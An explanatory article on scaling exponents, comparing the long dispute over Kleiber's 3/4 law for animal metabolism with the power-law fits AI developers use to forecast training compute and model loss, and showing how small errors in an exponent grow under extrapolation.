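# Kleiber's law and AI scaling laws: do exponents stay constant as systems grow?

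## What a scaling exponent is and how an error in it grows

Under Kleiber's law, an animal's basal metabolic rate, the rate at which it uses energy at rest, rises more slowly than its body mass, roughly as mass to the power 3/4. Max Kleiber proposed the law in 1932, and biologists still dispute whether the exponent is 3/4 and whether one exponent holds for all animals.

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on relations of the same mathematical form. They train a series of small models, fit a line to the results and extend it to predict what a much larger model will cost and how well it will perform. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that developers can typically afford to train their largest models only once. They therefore have to make the forecast before they can test it. The dispute over Kleiber's law raises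 the question of whether the slope of the line stays the same once systems grow well past the sizes that anyone has measured.

### Power laws, exponents and regimes

A power law has the form y = a·x^b. The exponent b sets how fast y changes as x grows, and the coefficient a sets the height of the curve. In biology, x is body mass M and y is metabolic rate B, which gives B = B₀·M^β. Huxley named this the allometric equation in 1932, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Scaling Laws in Biological Systems* (Ribeiro and Pereira, 2021). Biologists call scaling allometric when a trait changes with body size at a different exponent from the one that simple proportion would give.

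Suppose y = 2·x^0.75. When x grows from 1 to 10,000, y grows from 2 to 2,000, so x grows by four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and y by three. Doubling the coefficient would double y at both sizes, but y would still grow by three orders of magnitude. An exponent below 1 makes the relation sublinear. With an exponent of 0.75, an animal 100 times heavier than another needs only about 32 times the energy, so each gram uses about a third as much. The relation is linear if the exponent is 1 and superlinear if it is above 1.

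Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x, a straight line with slope b, which is why researchers plot such data on logarithmic axes. Altmann (2024) notes in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* that multiplying x by a constant, as when switching from kilograms to grams, changes the coefficient but not the exponent. A power law has no characteristic size. This makes it convenient but also tempting to apply too widely, because the formula doesn't show where it stops applying.

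Real data often curve on a log-log plot. The local exponent is the slope of that curve at a particular size, and it is the same at every size only if the relation is a pure power law. One common cause of curvature is that the quantity is a sum of several power laws. If their coefficients are positive and their exponents differ, the local exponent rises with size because the fastest-growing term makes up a growing share of the total. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proves this and concludes that fits on small models underestimate the exponent that governs large ones. In the paper's toy model of the work needed to correct unsafe behavior in AI systems, which uses illustrative parameters, the fastest-growing component under correction has an exponent of 1.15, but a fit over the sizes available to an observer gives 0.91. Because the fitted exponent is below 1, the observer would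 conclude that the work shrinks relative to the size of the AI model, when in the long run it grows faster than the model.

A regime is a range of sizes, a group of organisms or a family of training methods within which a single exponent fits the data. Much of the argument about scaling in biology and AI is about where one regime ends and the next begins.

### What stands in for mass and metabolism in AI

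The usual counterpart of body mass is the number of parameters, N, which are the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to process each piece of text, so the number of these active parameters is a better guide to the computation required than the total.

Metabolic rate has no single counterpart in AI, where researchers have related model size to at least four quantities. Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. Energy per token is the energy a trained model uses for each token, or word fragment, that it reads or writes. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Task performance is success at useful tasks such as answering questions or writing code. Energy per token is the closest in kind to metabolic rate, since both measure the energy used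 in operation. Most published scaling laws describe loss.

Two accounting rules connect size to compute, and both come from counting the steps in a transformer, the standard design for language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the count. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or about 2N per token, and it is also the cost of generating a token once training is over. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The total is 6N per training token, and for D training tokens:

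C ≈ 6ND

Hoffmann and colleagues' model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule, training it took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, and generating each token takes about 1.4 × 10^11.

Both rules leave out attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones in the text. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. In the design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, the extra compute as a share of 2N is the context length divided by twelve times the network's width. That is about 5 percent for a context of 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, but for 100,000 tokens and a width of 8,000 it would roughly double the total. The approximation is good at ordinary training lengths. Hoffmann and colleagues made a fuller count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

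The full count of operations is a sum of power laws. For models of fixed proportions, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) breaks the count for a forward pass into three terms, which grow as N, N^(2/3) (for attention) and N^(1/3) (for the vocabulary). The local exponent is therefore below 1 in small models and rises toward 1 in large ones, as Canale's result implies.

These exponents follow from arithmetic, whereas Kleiber's came from measurement. They also depend on what the developer holds fixed. Training compute rises in proportion to N if D stays constant, but as N² if the developer raises D in proportion to N.

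### The standard formula for loss

No such count predicts how good a model will be, so researchers fit a curve to the results of many training runs. The form that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed has become standard:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by limiting the model to N parameters, since a network of that size falls short of the ideal predictor even after perfect training. The third term is the loss added by training on only D tokens for a limited number of steps. A and B are coefficients, and α and β are the loss exponents. These four numbers and E all come from fitting. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents this formula together with C ≈ 6ND.

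If α is 0.3, multiplying the parameters by ten halves the second term and leaves the other two unchanged, so a developer who keeps adding parameters without adding data soon gains very little. For the same reason, an exponent for loss is meaningless unless we know what is on the horizontal axis. Suppose α and β are both 0.3 and the developer splits extra compute evenly between parameters and data. Ten times the compute then allows only about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data, so the reducible part of the loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.15, half the exponent for parameters or data alone.

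The same form can describe task performance. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) replaces L with the negative logarithm of the rate at which a model solves a problem within k attempts.

### How the error grows

Suppose the true relation is y = a·x^b and a forecaster uses the exponent b + δ. Let the two curves agree at some size x₀ inside the measured range. At a size k orders of magnitude larger, the true value has grown by a factor of 10^(kb) and the forecast by 10^(k(b + δ)). Dividing the second by the first leaves

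10^(kδ)

The coefficient cancels, and so does b. Only the size of the error and the distance of the extrapolation remain.

| Error in the exponent (δ) | 1 order of magnitude | 3 orders | 6 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| 0.05 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 1/12 (3/4 minus 2/3) | 1.21 | 1.78 | 3.16 |
| 0.20 | 1.58 | 3.98 | 15.8 |

An error of 0.05 in the exponent thus becomes an error of a factor of two over six orders of magnitude. The third row shows the dispute among biologists, in which the main alternative to 3/4 is 2/3. Ribeiro and Pereira compare a 2-gram mouse with a two-tonne elephant, whose masses differ by six orders of magnitude. With an exponent of 2/3, the elephant uses 10,000 times as much energy as the mouse. With 3/4, it uses about 31,600 times as much, which is 3.2 times the figure for 2/3.

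For loss, the factor applies only to the part above E. If E is 1.7 and a forecaster expects another 0.2 on top, a twofold error in that part means a loss of 1.8 or 2.1 instead of 1.9. That looks like a small error, but an error in the exponent has a much larger effect on estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted loss against compute with an exponent of about 0.050 and no constant term. With that exponent, halving the loss takes 6.0 orders of magnitude more compute, compared with 5.5 if the exponent is 0.055. The difference of 0.005 changes the compute required by a factor of about 3.5.

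The rule also shows that a successful test near the fitted range can prove little. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), a study of models whose units fire in discrete pulses, tested its fit on one model trained with ten times more compute than any in the fit. The predicted loss was 2.74 and the measured loss was 2.76. The forecast was good, but over a tenfold increase in compute, an exponent wrong by 0.05 would have shifted the reducible part of the loss by only 12 percent.

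### Three ways to get the exponent wrong

Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Altmann gives this as the reason for a rule of thumb that a power law should hold over more than two orders of magnitude before anyone accepts it. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) compares 64 fits to size distributions, which record how often events of each size occur. Fits over less than about three orders of magnitude gave slopes from 1.5 to 4.3, while those over wider ranges clustered at 1.99 ± 0.30. Some of that scatter may reflect real differences between the systems, and a size distribution is not the same as a quantity plotted against system size. Even so, slopes from the narrower fits would be hard to trust.

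A high R², the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for, does not guarantee an accurate exponent. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) warns that R² can be high even when the data do not follow a power law. In data on cities, Altmann found that changing the minimum population for inclusion moved the exponent by around 0.2, far more than the standard error of the fit, while R² stayed very high. The cutoff matters because small cities are numerous. The smaller half of Brazil's municipalities hold 8 percent of its people but supply half the data points. AI data have a similar imbalance because small training runs cost less, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that very small models led to different projections from larger ones.

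Ignoring a constant term causes a different kind of error, in which the measured exponent shrinks with size even though the true exponent is fixed. Suppose a loss has a floor of 2 and a reducible part that also starts at 2 and falls with an exponent of 0.3. At sizes 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the loss is 4.00, 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25. Someone who ignores the floor and measures the slope between successive points on log-log axes gets 0.125, 0.079 and 0.046 instead of 0.3. Extending a straight line through the first two points on those axes gives a loss of 1.69 at size 1,000, which is impossible because it is below the floor.

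In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) measured the effect of leaving out the constant E, using six models from Pythia, a public series of language models of different sizes. Leaving it out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error of the fit almost ten times worse. They conclude that a plot of loss on logarithmic axes should be curved. Kaplan and colleagues, whose fits had no constant, saw no bend at the upper end of trends spanning more than six orders of magnitude, though they acknowledged that performance must flatten out eventually. Nobody can observe E directly. Researchers estimate it in the same fit as the exponent, so an error in one can hide an error in the other until they forecast beyond the measured range.

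Pooling unlike groups can produce a slope that matches none of them. Ribeiro and Pereira note that the coefficient B₀ varies from one taxonomic group to another. Suppose two groups both follow an exponent of 2/3. One has members of mass 1, 10 and 100, the other has members of mass 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and the heavier group's coefficient is twice as large. A least-squares line through all six points has a slope of 0.74. These numbers are invented, and others would give a different slope, but in general a difference in coefficient between small and large groups can be mistaken for a difference in exponent. In AI, the largest models also tend to be the newest, with better data and training methods, so a line through several generations of models mixes the gains from size with the gains from other improvements.

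To judge a reported exponent, a reader needs to know four things: what the researchers measured and how they counted size, what range they covered, which exponent they found and how uncertain it was, and what happened when someone went outside that range or changed the method. Papers on AI often make even the exponent and its uncertainty hard to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of the field, found that over half gave little or no information on how the curve was fitted. Tests outside the original range or with a different method matter most for prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) observes that a scaling law may summarize behavior without supplying a complete causal mechanism. Without a mechanism, only measurements at larger sizes can show where a regime ends.

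## Metabolic rate in mammals and birds: two-thirds or three-quarters

An animal at rest turns almost all the energy it uses into heat, which has to leave through its body surface. For animals of the same shape and density, surface area grows as the square of length and mass as the cube, so surface area grows as mass to the power 2/3. If a resting animal produces only as much heat as its surface can shed, its basal metabolic rate should also grow as mass to the power 2/3. Biologists call this the surface law.

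The idea that metabolic rate depends on heat loss is much older than Kleiber's law. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* (Ballesteros, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Sarrus and Rameaux, who proposed it in 1839, and to Max Rubner, who tested it in dogs in 1883. Physiologists then used an exponent of 2/3 for several decades.

### Kleiber's thirteen points

In 1932 Kleiber compared 13 average metabolic rates for mammals and birds, from a dove of 0.15 kg to a steer of 679 kg. *Life's Universal Scaling Laws* (West and Brown, 2004) redraws the plot and gives its slope as 0.74, with errors of about 10 percent in the individual values. Although the sample was small, the masses covered 3.7 orders of magnitude. Over that range, the difference between 0.74 and the surface law's 2/3 adds up to a factor of about 1.8 in metabolic rate, far more than errors of 10 percent can explain.

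Brody and Procter, who published in the same year, fitted separate exponents of about 0.73 for mammals and 0.64 for birds. The surface law therefore looked wrong for mammals but roughly right for birds.

Rounding 0.74 to 3/4 was partly a matter of convenience. According to the review *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* (2020), biologists at first treated 3/4 as a rounded summary of the data, not as a law of nature. A 3/4 power was also easy to calculate on a slide rule, by taking two square roots and cubing the result.

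A 4,000-kilogram elephant weighs 200,000 times as much as a 20-gram mouse. With an exponent of 3/4, the elephant would use about 9,500 times as much energy as the mouse, or 1/21 as much per gram. With an exponent of 2/3, it would use only about 3,400 times as much, or 1/58 as much per gram. Kleiber's rounding of the exponent from 0.74 to 0.75 matters little by comparison, since it raises the elephant's predicted energy use by 13 percent.

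Some later compilations that seemed to confirm 3/4 were less independent than they looked. Dodds, Rothman and Weitz re-examined the data behind the consensus in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* (2001). Brody's influential 1945 list of 67 mammals gives an exponent of 0.73, but 32 of its entries were not plain measurements. Brody had calculated most of these from earlier equations and adjusted a few for the animals' activity. The other 35 entries give 0.72. Biologists often cite Hemmingsen's 1960 monograph as evidence that the law is universal. Hemmingsen gave his line for mammals a slope of 0.73 because Kleiber and Brody had already arrived at that value, instead of fitting the line to his data.

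### The dispute over data and method

Heusner reopened the question in 1982, as Agutter and Wheatley describe in *Metabolic scaling* (2004). He found an exponent near 0.67 within any single species of mammal and concluded that 3/4 was a statistical artifact of comparing different species. In later work he placed small and large mammals on two parallel lines, both with a slope of about 0.67 but different coefficients. If the large mammals have the higher coefficient, the slope of 3/4 could come from the pooling error described in the previous section.

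Feldman and McMahon disputed Heusner's analysis in 1983. Agutter and Wheatley point out that even if Heusner was right, the coefficient must rise with body size, roughly as mass to the power 0.09, for each species to follow 2/3 while the line across species slopes at about 3/4. The surface law gives no reason for that rise, so Heusner's account leaves the slope across species unexplained.

Dodds and colleagues tested whether the data justified rejecting an exponent of 2/3. They refitted the best-known data sets separately for mammals below and above about 10 kg.

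| Data set | Exponent below 10 kg | Exponent above 10 kg | Exponent at all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiber, 13 species | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Brody, 35 measured species | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Heusner, 391 species | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

In every row the exponent is higher for the heavier animals. Even Kleiber's 13 points show the difference, although only five of them lie below 10 kg. For all of Heusner's mammals together, the standard test of a fitted slope rejects both 2/3 and 3/4. The exponents for large mammals are much less certain than those for small ones. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, fitted 33 of Heusner's species above 10 kg and got a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.06, which includes both 3/4 and 1 (simple proportionality).

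White and Seymour's 2003 paper, *Mammalian basal metabolic rate is proportional to body mass(2/3)*, found an exponent of 2/3 in a new compilation of data on 619 species from 19 orders (large groups such as rodents and primates). White and Seymour corrected the metabolic rates to a common body temperature, because warmer bodies use energy faster and large mammals are slightly warmer on average. They also left out several groups, including shrews, rabbits and cud-chewing animals, because these seldom reach the resting, fasting state that basal metabolic rate requires. A cow, for example, may still be digesting days after its last meal. To keep families with many measured species from dominating the result, they averaged the data by genus, family and order and fitted a line at each level.

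Savage, Gillooly and colleagues, including West and Brown, responded in defense of the 3/4 exponent in *The predominance of quarter-power scaling in biology* (2004). They calculated that the temperature correction lowers the exponent by only 0.02, a quarter of the gap between 3/4 and 2/3. In their view, the exclusions were a bigger problem because they removed most of the smallest and largest mammals, shortening the mass range from 5.5 to 4.5 orders of magnitude. Averaging by taxonomic order left 17 points spanning only 2.5 orders of magnitude, a range so short that the fitted exponent could easily be off by the difference between 2/3 and 3/4.

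Savage and colleagues then built their own data set of 626 species. In earlier compilations, they found misplaced decimal points, shifted rows and tenfold differences between values for the same species taken from the same original study. A line fitted to all the species had a slope of 0.712, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.699 to 0.724, which excludes both 2/3 and 3/4. But 477 of the species weigh less than 1 kg. To give every size equal influence, they sorted the species into 52 narrow mass classes, averaged each class and fitted a line to the averages. The slope rose to 0.737, with an interval of 0.711 to 0.762, which includes 3/4 and excludes 2/3.

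Binning is a reasonable way to keep the many mice and voles from dominating the fit. But if a single straight line described all mammals, reweighting the data would not consistently change its slope. The rise from 0.712 to 0.737 when large animals counted for more suggests that the slope is steeper among them.

Savage and colleagues also argued that basal metabolic rate is a poor test case, because few wild animals spend their lives resting and fasting. The exponent for the energy mammals use in the wild was 0.749. Heart rate and breathing rate fell with mass, with exponents of −0.251 and −0.256, close to the −1/4 that a 3/4 law implies for rates per gram. Maximal metabolic rate during exercise had an exponent of 0.83, with an interval that excluded both 2/3 and 3/4. These results are fair evidence that quarter powers are common in mammalian physiology, but they do not settle the exponent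 for basal rate.

For birds, Dodds and colleagues found an exponent of 0.664 across 398 species and firmly rejected 3/4. Savage and colleagues objected that pooling two different groups of birds had lowered this figure. Passerines, the perching birds that make up about half of all bird species, use more energy for their mass than other birds do, and most of them are small. Fitted separately, the two groups have exponents of about 0.72 to 0.75. Heusner had made the opposite argument about mammals, that pooling had raised their exponent above its true value.

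Both sides used much the same measurements. Altmann likewise finds that disputes over statistical laws in general persist mainly because researchers differ in methods, models and interpretations, and much less because of new findings. By 2009, further papers had found that neither 2/3 nor 3/4 fitted mammals. Sieg et al. (2009) listed the questions still unsettled: how many measurements meet the definition of basal rate, which regression method to use, and whether to correct for common ancestry.

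### A curve in place of a line

In 2010 Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues, in *Curvature in metabolic scaling*, argued that the two camps had been fitting straight lines to different parts of a curve. They used a compilation by the zoologist Brian McNab of 637 mammal species, spanning six orders of magnitude in mass, and added one term to the usual equation:

log B = β₀ + β₁·log M + β₂·(log M)²

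If β₂ is zero, the equation is an ordinary power law. The fitted value was 0.032, with a standard error of 0.005. If β₂ were really zero, an estimate that far from zero would arise by chance about once in a billion trials. The extra term raised the share of variation explained only from 95.8 to 96.1 percent, but the bend is visible at the ends of the range. Kolokotrones and colleagues had left the orca and the elephant out of the fit, and the curve predicted both well, while a straight line did not.

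For 447 of the species, Kolokotrones and colleagues could also account for body temperature. The local exponent then rose from 0.57 for the smallest mammals to 0.87 for the largest. By their coefficients, it is 2/3 at about 160 grams, roughly the weight of a small rat, and 3/4 at about 4 kg, roughly the weight of a cat. A straight line fitted to curved data has a slope close to the curve's slope at the average size in the sample. They could therefore predict the exponents of earlier studies from the spread of body sizes alone. Those exponents were near 2/3 in data sets with few large mammals and nearer 3/4 in data sets with more of them.

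Painter had found the same trend five years earlier in White and Seymour's data. The exponent was 0.65 for species under 200 grams and 0.90 for those above 10 kg, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

The version of the curve fitted without body temperature implies that a 4,000-kilogram elephant uses about 16,000 times as much energy as a 20-gram mouse, which is more than either classical law predicts. The 3/4 law gives 9,500 times. The average exponent between the two animals on the curve is 0.79. Extrapolating a 2/3 exponent from small mammals would underestimate the elephant's energy use almost fivefold.

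Kolokotrones and colleagues also speculated that the rising exponent might limit the size of animals. If the exponent keeps rising, it eventually passes 1, and heavier animals then need more energy per gram instead of less. Their temperature-corrected curve reaches 1 at about 100 tonnes, near the mass of the blue whale. This estimate is fragile, because the coefficients they give for the fit without temperature put the same point at only 14 tonnes, far below the mass of the largest whales. They acknowledged that the steep rise at the upper end might reflect the shortage of data on large animals.

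Not everyone accepts that the relation is curved. Griebeler and Werner (2016), in *Mass, phylogeny, and temperature are sufficient to explain differences in metabolic scaling*, compared 16 models for each of 17 orders of mammals and for mammals as a whole, with and without corrections for temperature and common ancestry. A straight line fit better than a curve in every group except pangolins and carnivores. They found no single exponent that suited all the orders. Kolokotrones and colleagues had also corrected for ancestry but still found curvature.

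The difference may come partly from the animals included. Griebeler and Werner needed temperature and ancestry data for every species, which left them with 519 species and no whales, elephants, horses or rhinoceroses. A single order is also a weak test. If its heaviest species weighs 100 times as much as its lightest, exponents of 2/3 and 3/4 give predictions of metabolic rate that differ by a factor of only 1.5 across that range, and mammals under 10 kg in Heusner's data typically depart from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.4. The curve might therefore be a feature of mammals in general, or it might result from combining orders that each follow a different straight line. Either way, the exponent for small mammals such as mice is the wrong one for predicting an elephant's metabolic rate.

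### Deriving three-quarters from blood vessels

While these disputes went on, theorists were trying to explain why the exponent should be 3/4. The most influential attempt was the 1997 model by West, Brown and Enquist (WBE). It treats the circulation as a network that branches from the aorta down to the capillaries, the tiny vessels where blood gives up its oxygen, and assumes that this network determines how metabolic rate changes with mass. *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory* (Savage, Deeds and Fontana, 2008) sets out the model's assumptions and the full calculation.

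Suppose every vessel divides into n smaller ones, with K rounds of branching between the aorta and the capillaries. The animal then has n^K capillaries.

1. Capillaries have the same size and the same flow in all mammals. Each one supports the same amount of metabolism, so metabolic rate B is proportional to n^K.
2. The network fills the body. A vessel of length l supplies a region with a volume of roughly l³, and the regions supplied at any one level add up to the whole body. One level further down there are n times as many vessels, each supplying 1/n of the volume, so length shrinks by a factor of n^(−1/3) at every branching.
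3. Branching preserves area. The heart pumps in pulses, and part of each pulse bounces back at a junction unless the cross-sections of the smaller vessels add up to that of the larger one. The model assumes that natural selection has minimized this waste. Each of the n smaller vessels then has 1/n of the area, so the radius shrinks by n^(−1/2).
4. The blood held at one level is the number of vessels times their cross-section times their length. Number times cross-section stays constant from level to level, so only length matters, and each level holds n^(1/3) times as much blood as the level below it. The capillaries together hold an amount proportional to n^K, and the aorta, K levels up, holds n^(K/3) times that amount. In a large animal the biggest vessels dominate the total, which therefore grows as n^K × n^(K/3), or n^(4K/3).
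5. Blood volume is proportional to body mass. Mass M thus grows as n^(4K/3) while B grows as n^K, which means that M is proportional to B^(4/3) and B to M^(3/4).

If each blood vessel splits in two, three extra rounds of branching give an animal eight times as many capillaries and eight times the metabolic rate. Its blood volume rises 16-fold, and its mass rises in proportion. Since 16 to the power 3/4 is 8, metabolic rate scales as mass to the power 3/4. Metabolic rate grows more slowly than mass because a larger body has to hold more blood in transit for each capillary.

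Dodds and colleagues disputed West, Brown and Enquist's claim that the conclusion follows from the principle of least waste. In the calculation for pulsing blood, the equations contradict one another and imply vessel walls of negative thickness. A reasonable correction gave an exponent of 6/7. The minimization also doesn't show that n is the same at every level. Savage and colleagues conceded this in 2008 and listed a constant n as a separate assumption. Dodds and colleagues also doubted the link between capillaries and basal rate, because not all capillaries deliver oxygen at once in a resting animal. The number of capillaries may be more closely related to the maximal rate.

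### The model's curve bends the wrong way

The exponent is exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large animal. In a real one, area-preserving branching cannot continue down to the capillaries, because friction in narrow vessels damps the pulse. The least wasteful arrangement there shrinks the radius by a factor of only n^(−1/3) at each branching. Total cross-section therefore increases at each level and the blood slows down, which gives it time to release oxygen. The increase in area exactly offsets the decrease in length, so every level in this part of the network holds the same amount of blood as the capillaries.

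West, Brown and Enquist calculated that the switch between the two kinds of branching comes a fixed number of levels above the capillaries, 24 if vessels divide in two. Since each of those levels holds an amount of blood proportional to the number of capillaries, together they add a term proportional to B:

M = s₁·B^(4/3) + s₂·B

Both s₁ and s₂ are positive constants. Summing exactly over the larger vessels makes s₂ slightly smaller, but 24 levels are more than enough to keep it positive.

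In a very small animal the term s₂·B dominates, so mass is proportional to metabolic rate and the exponent is 1. In a very large one s₁·B^(4/3) dominates and the exponent is 3/4. Where the two terms are equal, the exponent is 6/7, or about 0.86. The full model predicts an exponent that falls toward 3/4 as animals get bigger, whereas Kolokotrones and colleagues measured one that rises from 0.57 to 0.87. A sum of power laws usually curves upward, but here the sum gives mass in terms of metabolic rate, so the curve bends downward when metabolic rate is plotted against mass.

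In 2008, Savage and colleagues used the most detailed version of the theory to model a set of mammals covering the eight orders of magnitude in body mass from shrew to whale. A straight line fitted to these model mammals had a slope of 0.81, rather than the 0.75 the theory was famous for explaining.

In 2004, Savage and colleagues had counted small mammals as evidence for the model. Shrews and other tiny mammals use more energy than a 3/4 line predicts, and Savage and colleagues wrote that WBE had predicted this and that Dodds and colleagues, and White and Seymour, had overlooked it. According to the 2008 calculation, small mammals would lie above the line if branching preserved area in every vessel, because s₂ would then be negative. Even then, the fitted exponent would stay close to 3/4 and never fall to 2/3. With the narrow vessels included, small mammals should lie below the line. West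 and Brown also describe metabolic rate as becoming proportional to mass in the smallest animals.

Kolokotrones and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2008 paper with Savage, later replied by keeping the model's central idea but moving the switch between the two kinds of branching. The curve bent the right way but fitted poorly when they placed the switch a fixed number of levels from the heart. Placing it at a fixed fraction of the way from heart to capillaries made the model fit nearly as well as their quadratic curve. They presented this version as a candidate for further study, since nobody had yet shown that real vessels are arranged this way. The change also seems to raise the exponent above the original 3/4. If a fraction f of the levels lies on the capillary side of the switch, the sum in step 4 gives a limiting exponent of 3/(4 − f).

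West and Brown defend the theory as an idealized first approximation that needs corrections for real animals, and they credit it with many predictions besides the metabolic exponent. For example, it predicts that the smallest possible mammal would weigh about 1 gram, close to the mass of a shrew, because below that mass even the main arteries would be too narrow to carry a pulse. This supports the idea that blood vessels constrain metabolism, but not the particular curve that the model predicts.

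### Other explanations

*Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) still counts the explanation of metabolic scaling among the great open questions of biology. The competing theories base their explanations on very different parts of the animal.

Banavar, Maritan and Rinaldo proposed a simpler network theory in 1999 that gets an exponent of 3/4 without assuming how vessels branch. Their model is a body of length L with delivery sites spread evenly through it. In three dimensions, the number of sites, and so the metabolic rate B, grows as L³. The distance blood travels to each site grows as L, so total blood volume grows as L⁴. If blood volume is proportional to body mass M, B grows as M^(3/4). In D dimensions, the exponent would be D/(D + 1).

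Dodds and colleagues saw a contradiction in this argument. If the delivery sites have a fixed size, L³ is proportional to body volume and therefore to mass. Blood volume would then have to grow both as M and as M^(4/3). Painter objected that the theory requires a site's rate of nutrient uptake to be independent of its distance from the heart, but almost all uptake takes place through capillary walls, at the far ends of the network.

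Ballesteros and colleagues returned to heat. They reasoned that an animal uses part of its energy for the work of staying alive, which should grow in proportion to the number of its cells and hence to its mass. The rest it loses as heat through its surface, which grows as mass to the power 2/3. Adding the two parts gives

B = a·M + b·M^(2/3)

The surface term dominates in small animals, so their exponent is close to 2/3. As animals get larger, the mass term begins to dominate and the exponent rises toward 1, which bends the curve in the direction that Kolokotrones and colleagues found. When the formula is fitted to the same 637 mammals, the two terms are equal at about 120 kg. The formula did much better than a pure power law and almost as well as the quadratic curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. For 510 species of flying birds, the mass term was nearly zero, which agrees with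 the exponent of about 2/3 that Dodds and colleagues had found for birds.

The surface law's weak point is its assumption that heat loss is proportional to skin area. Savage and colleagues, arguing against the law in 2004, noted that mammals and birds also adjust their heat loss through fur and feathers, posture, sweating, panting and blood flow to the skin. Agutter and Wheatley add that heat loss is unlikely to control metabolism in cold-blooded animals and microbes, where exponents also vary.

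Painter's explanation is based on measurements of organs and tissues and doesn't rely on heat loss or networks. Muscle, bone and heart make up about the same share of the body in all mammals, so their mass grows with an exponent near 1. The brain and the thin layers of active cells that line the skin and gut grow more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.71. In the laboratory, tissue from larger mammals also uses less oxygen per gram, with an exponent of about −0.14. Together, these figures give a metabolic rate with two parts, one that grows as M^0.57 and another that grows as M^0.86. The exponent for the whole animal must then rise from 0.57 toward 0.86 as body mass increases, because the faster-growing part makes up more of the total. Kolokotrones and colleagues later measured almost the same range. However, the model leaves out the liver and kidneys and does not explain why tissue from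 large animals is less active.

A good fit to the known mammals therefore does little to show which mechanism is right. The curves diverge only beyond the range of measured body masses. For an animal of 100 tonnes, the temperature-corrected quadratic curve gives a local exponent of about 1.01, the heat-loss formula gives about 0.97, and Painter's model gives at most 0.86.

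## Metabolic rate across all life

Body mass spans about 22 orders of magnitude from the smallest bacteria to the largest whales. Energy use per gram varies far less over that range than Kleiber's 3/4 exponent predicts. If the exponent held throughout, a gram of whale would use about 1/300,000 as much energy as a gram of bacteria.

Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues (2023), in *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components*, combined earlier compilations into a set of about 10,500 measurements on 2,912 species. They fitted basal rate against the mass of carbon in each organism and got an exponent of 0.95 ± 0.003. Over 22 orders of magnitude in mass, using 0.75 instead of 0.95 would change the predicted rate by a factor of 25,000.

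### One line, several slopes

Ilker and colleagues split 7,095 data points from this collection by type of organism and found a different exponent in each group. Ectotherms are animals whose body temperature changes with their surroundings, such as fish, reptiles and insects. Eukaryotes have cells with a nucleus, while prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea) do not.

| Group | Exponent | R² for rate per gram |
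|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Birds | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Ectotherms | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Single-celled eukaryotes | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Prokaryotes | 1.11 | 0.033 |

The last column shows how much of the variation in metabolic rate per unit of mass is explained by body size. A plot of total metabolic rate against mass has a high R² for almost any group with a wide range of sizes, simply because bigger organisms use more energy, so Ilker and colleagues first divided each rate by mass. If metabolic rate were exactly proportional to mass, body size would explain none of the remaining variation.

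For mammals and birds, size explains about four-fifths of the variation in energy use per gram, so their sublinear exponents reflect a real pattern. The data are much noisier for ectotherms and for plants, which have an R² of 0.41. Size explains 15 percent of the variation among single-celled eukaryotes and about 3 percent among prokaryotes. Ilker and colleagues call separate power laws for these last two groups tenuous and warn against reading much into the gap between their exponents and 1. A low R² doesn't prove that the exponent is exactly 1, since a shallow slope explains little variation even when it is real.

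The linear trend is only a rough guide. Ilker and colleagues put the average at about 0.004 watts per gram, and 86 percent of the organisms fall within a factor of ten of it. That is a 100-fold range, though it looks narrow on a graph covering 22 orders of magnitude. For a 60 kg person, the trend predicts about three times the true oxygen consumption.

The measurements also differ in kind across the range. Researchers measure basal rates in resting, fasting animals, in plants kept in the dark, and in microbes starved of nutrients. Ilker and colleagues' data set adjusts ectotherms, plants and microbes to 25°C but leaves mammals and birds at their own, warmer body temperatures. Under a typical temperature correction, being 12°C warmer raises metabolic rate about 2.7-fold. The heaviest animal measured directly is a five-tonne orca, trained to rest under a hood placed over its blowhole. The points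 for larger whales are extrapolated from smaller species.

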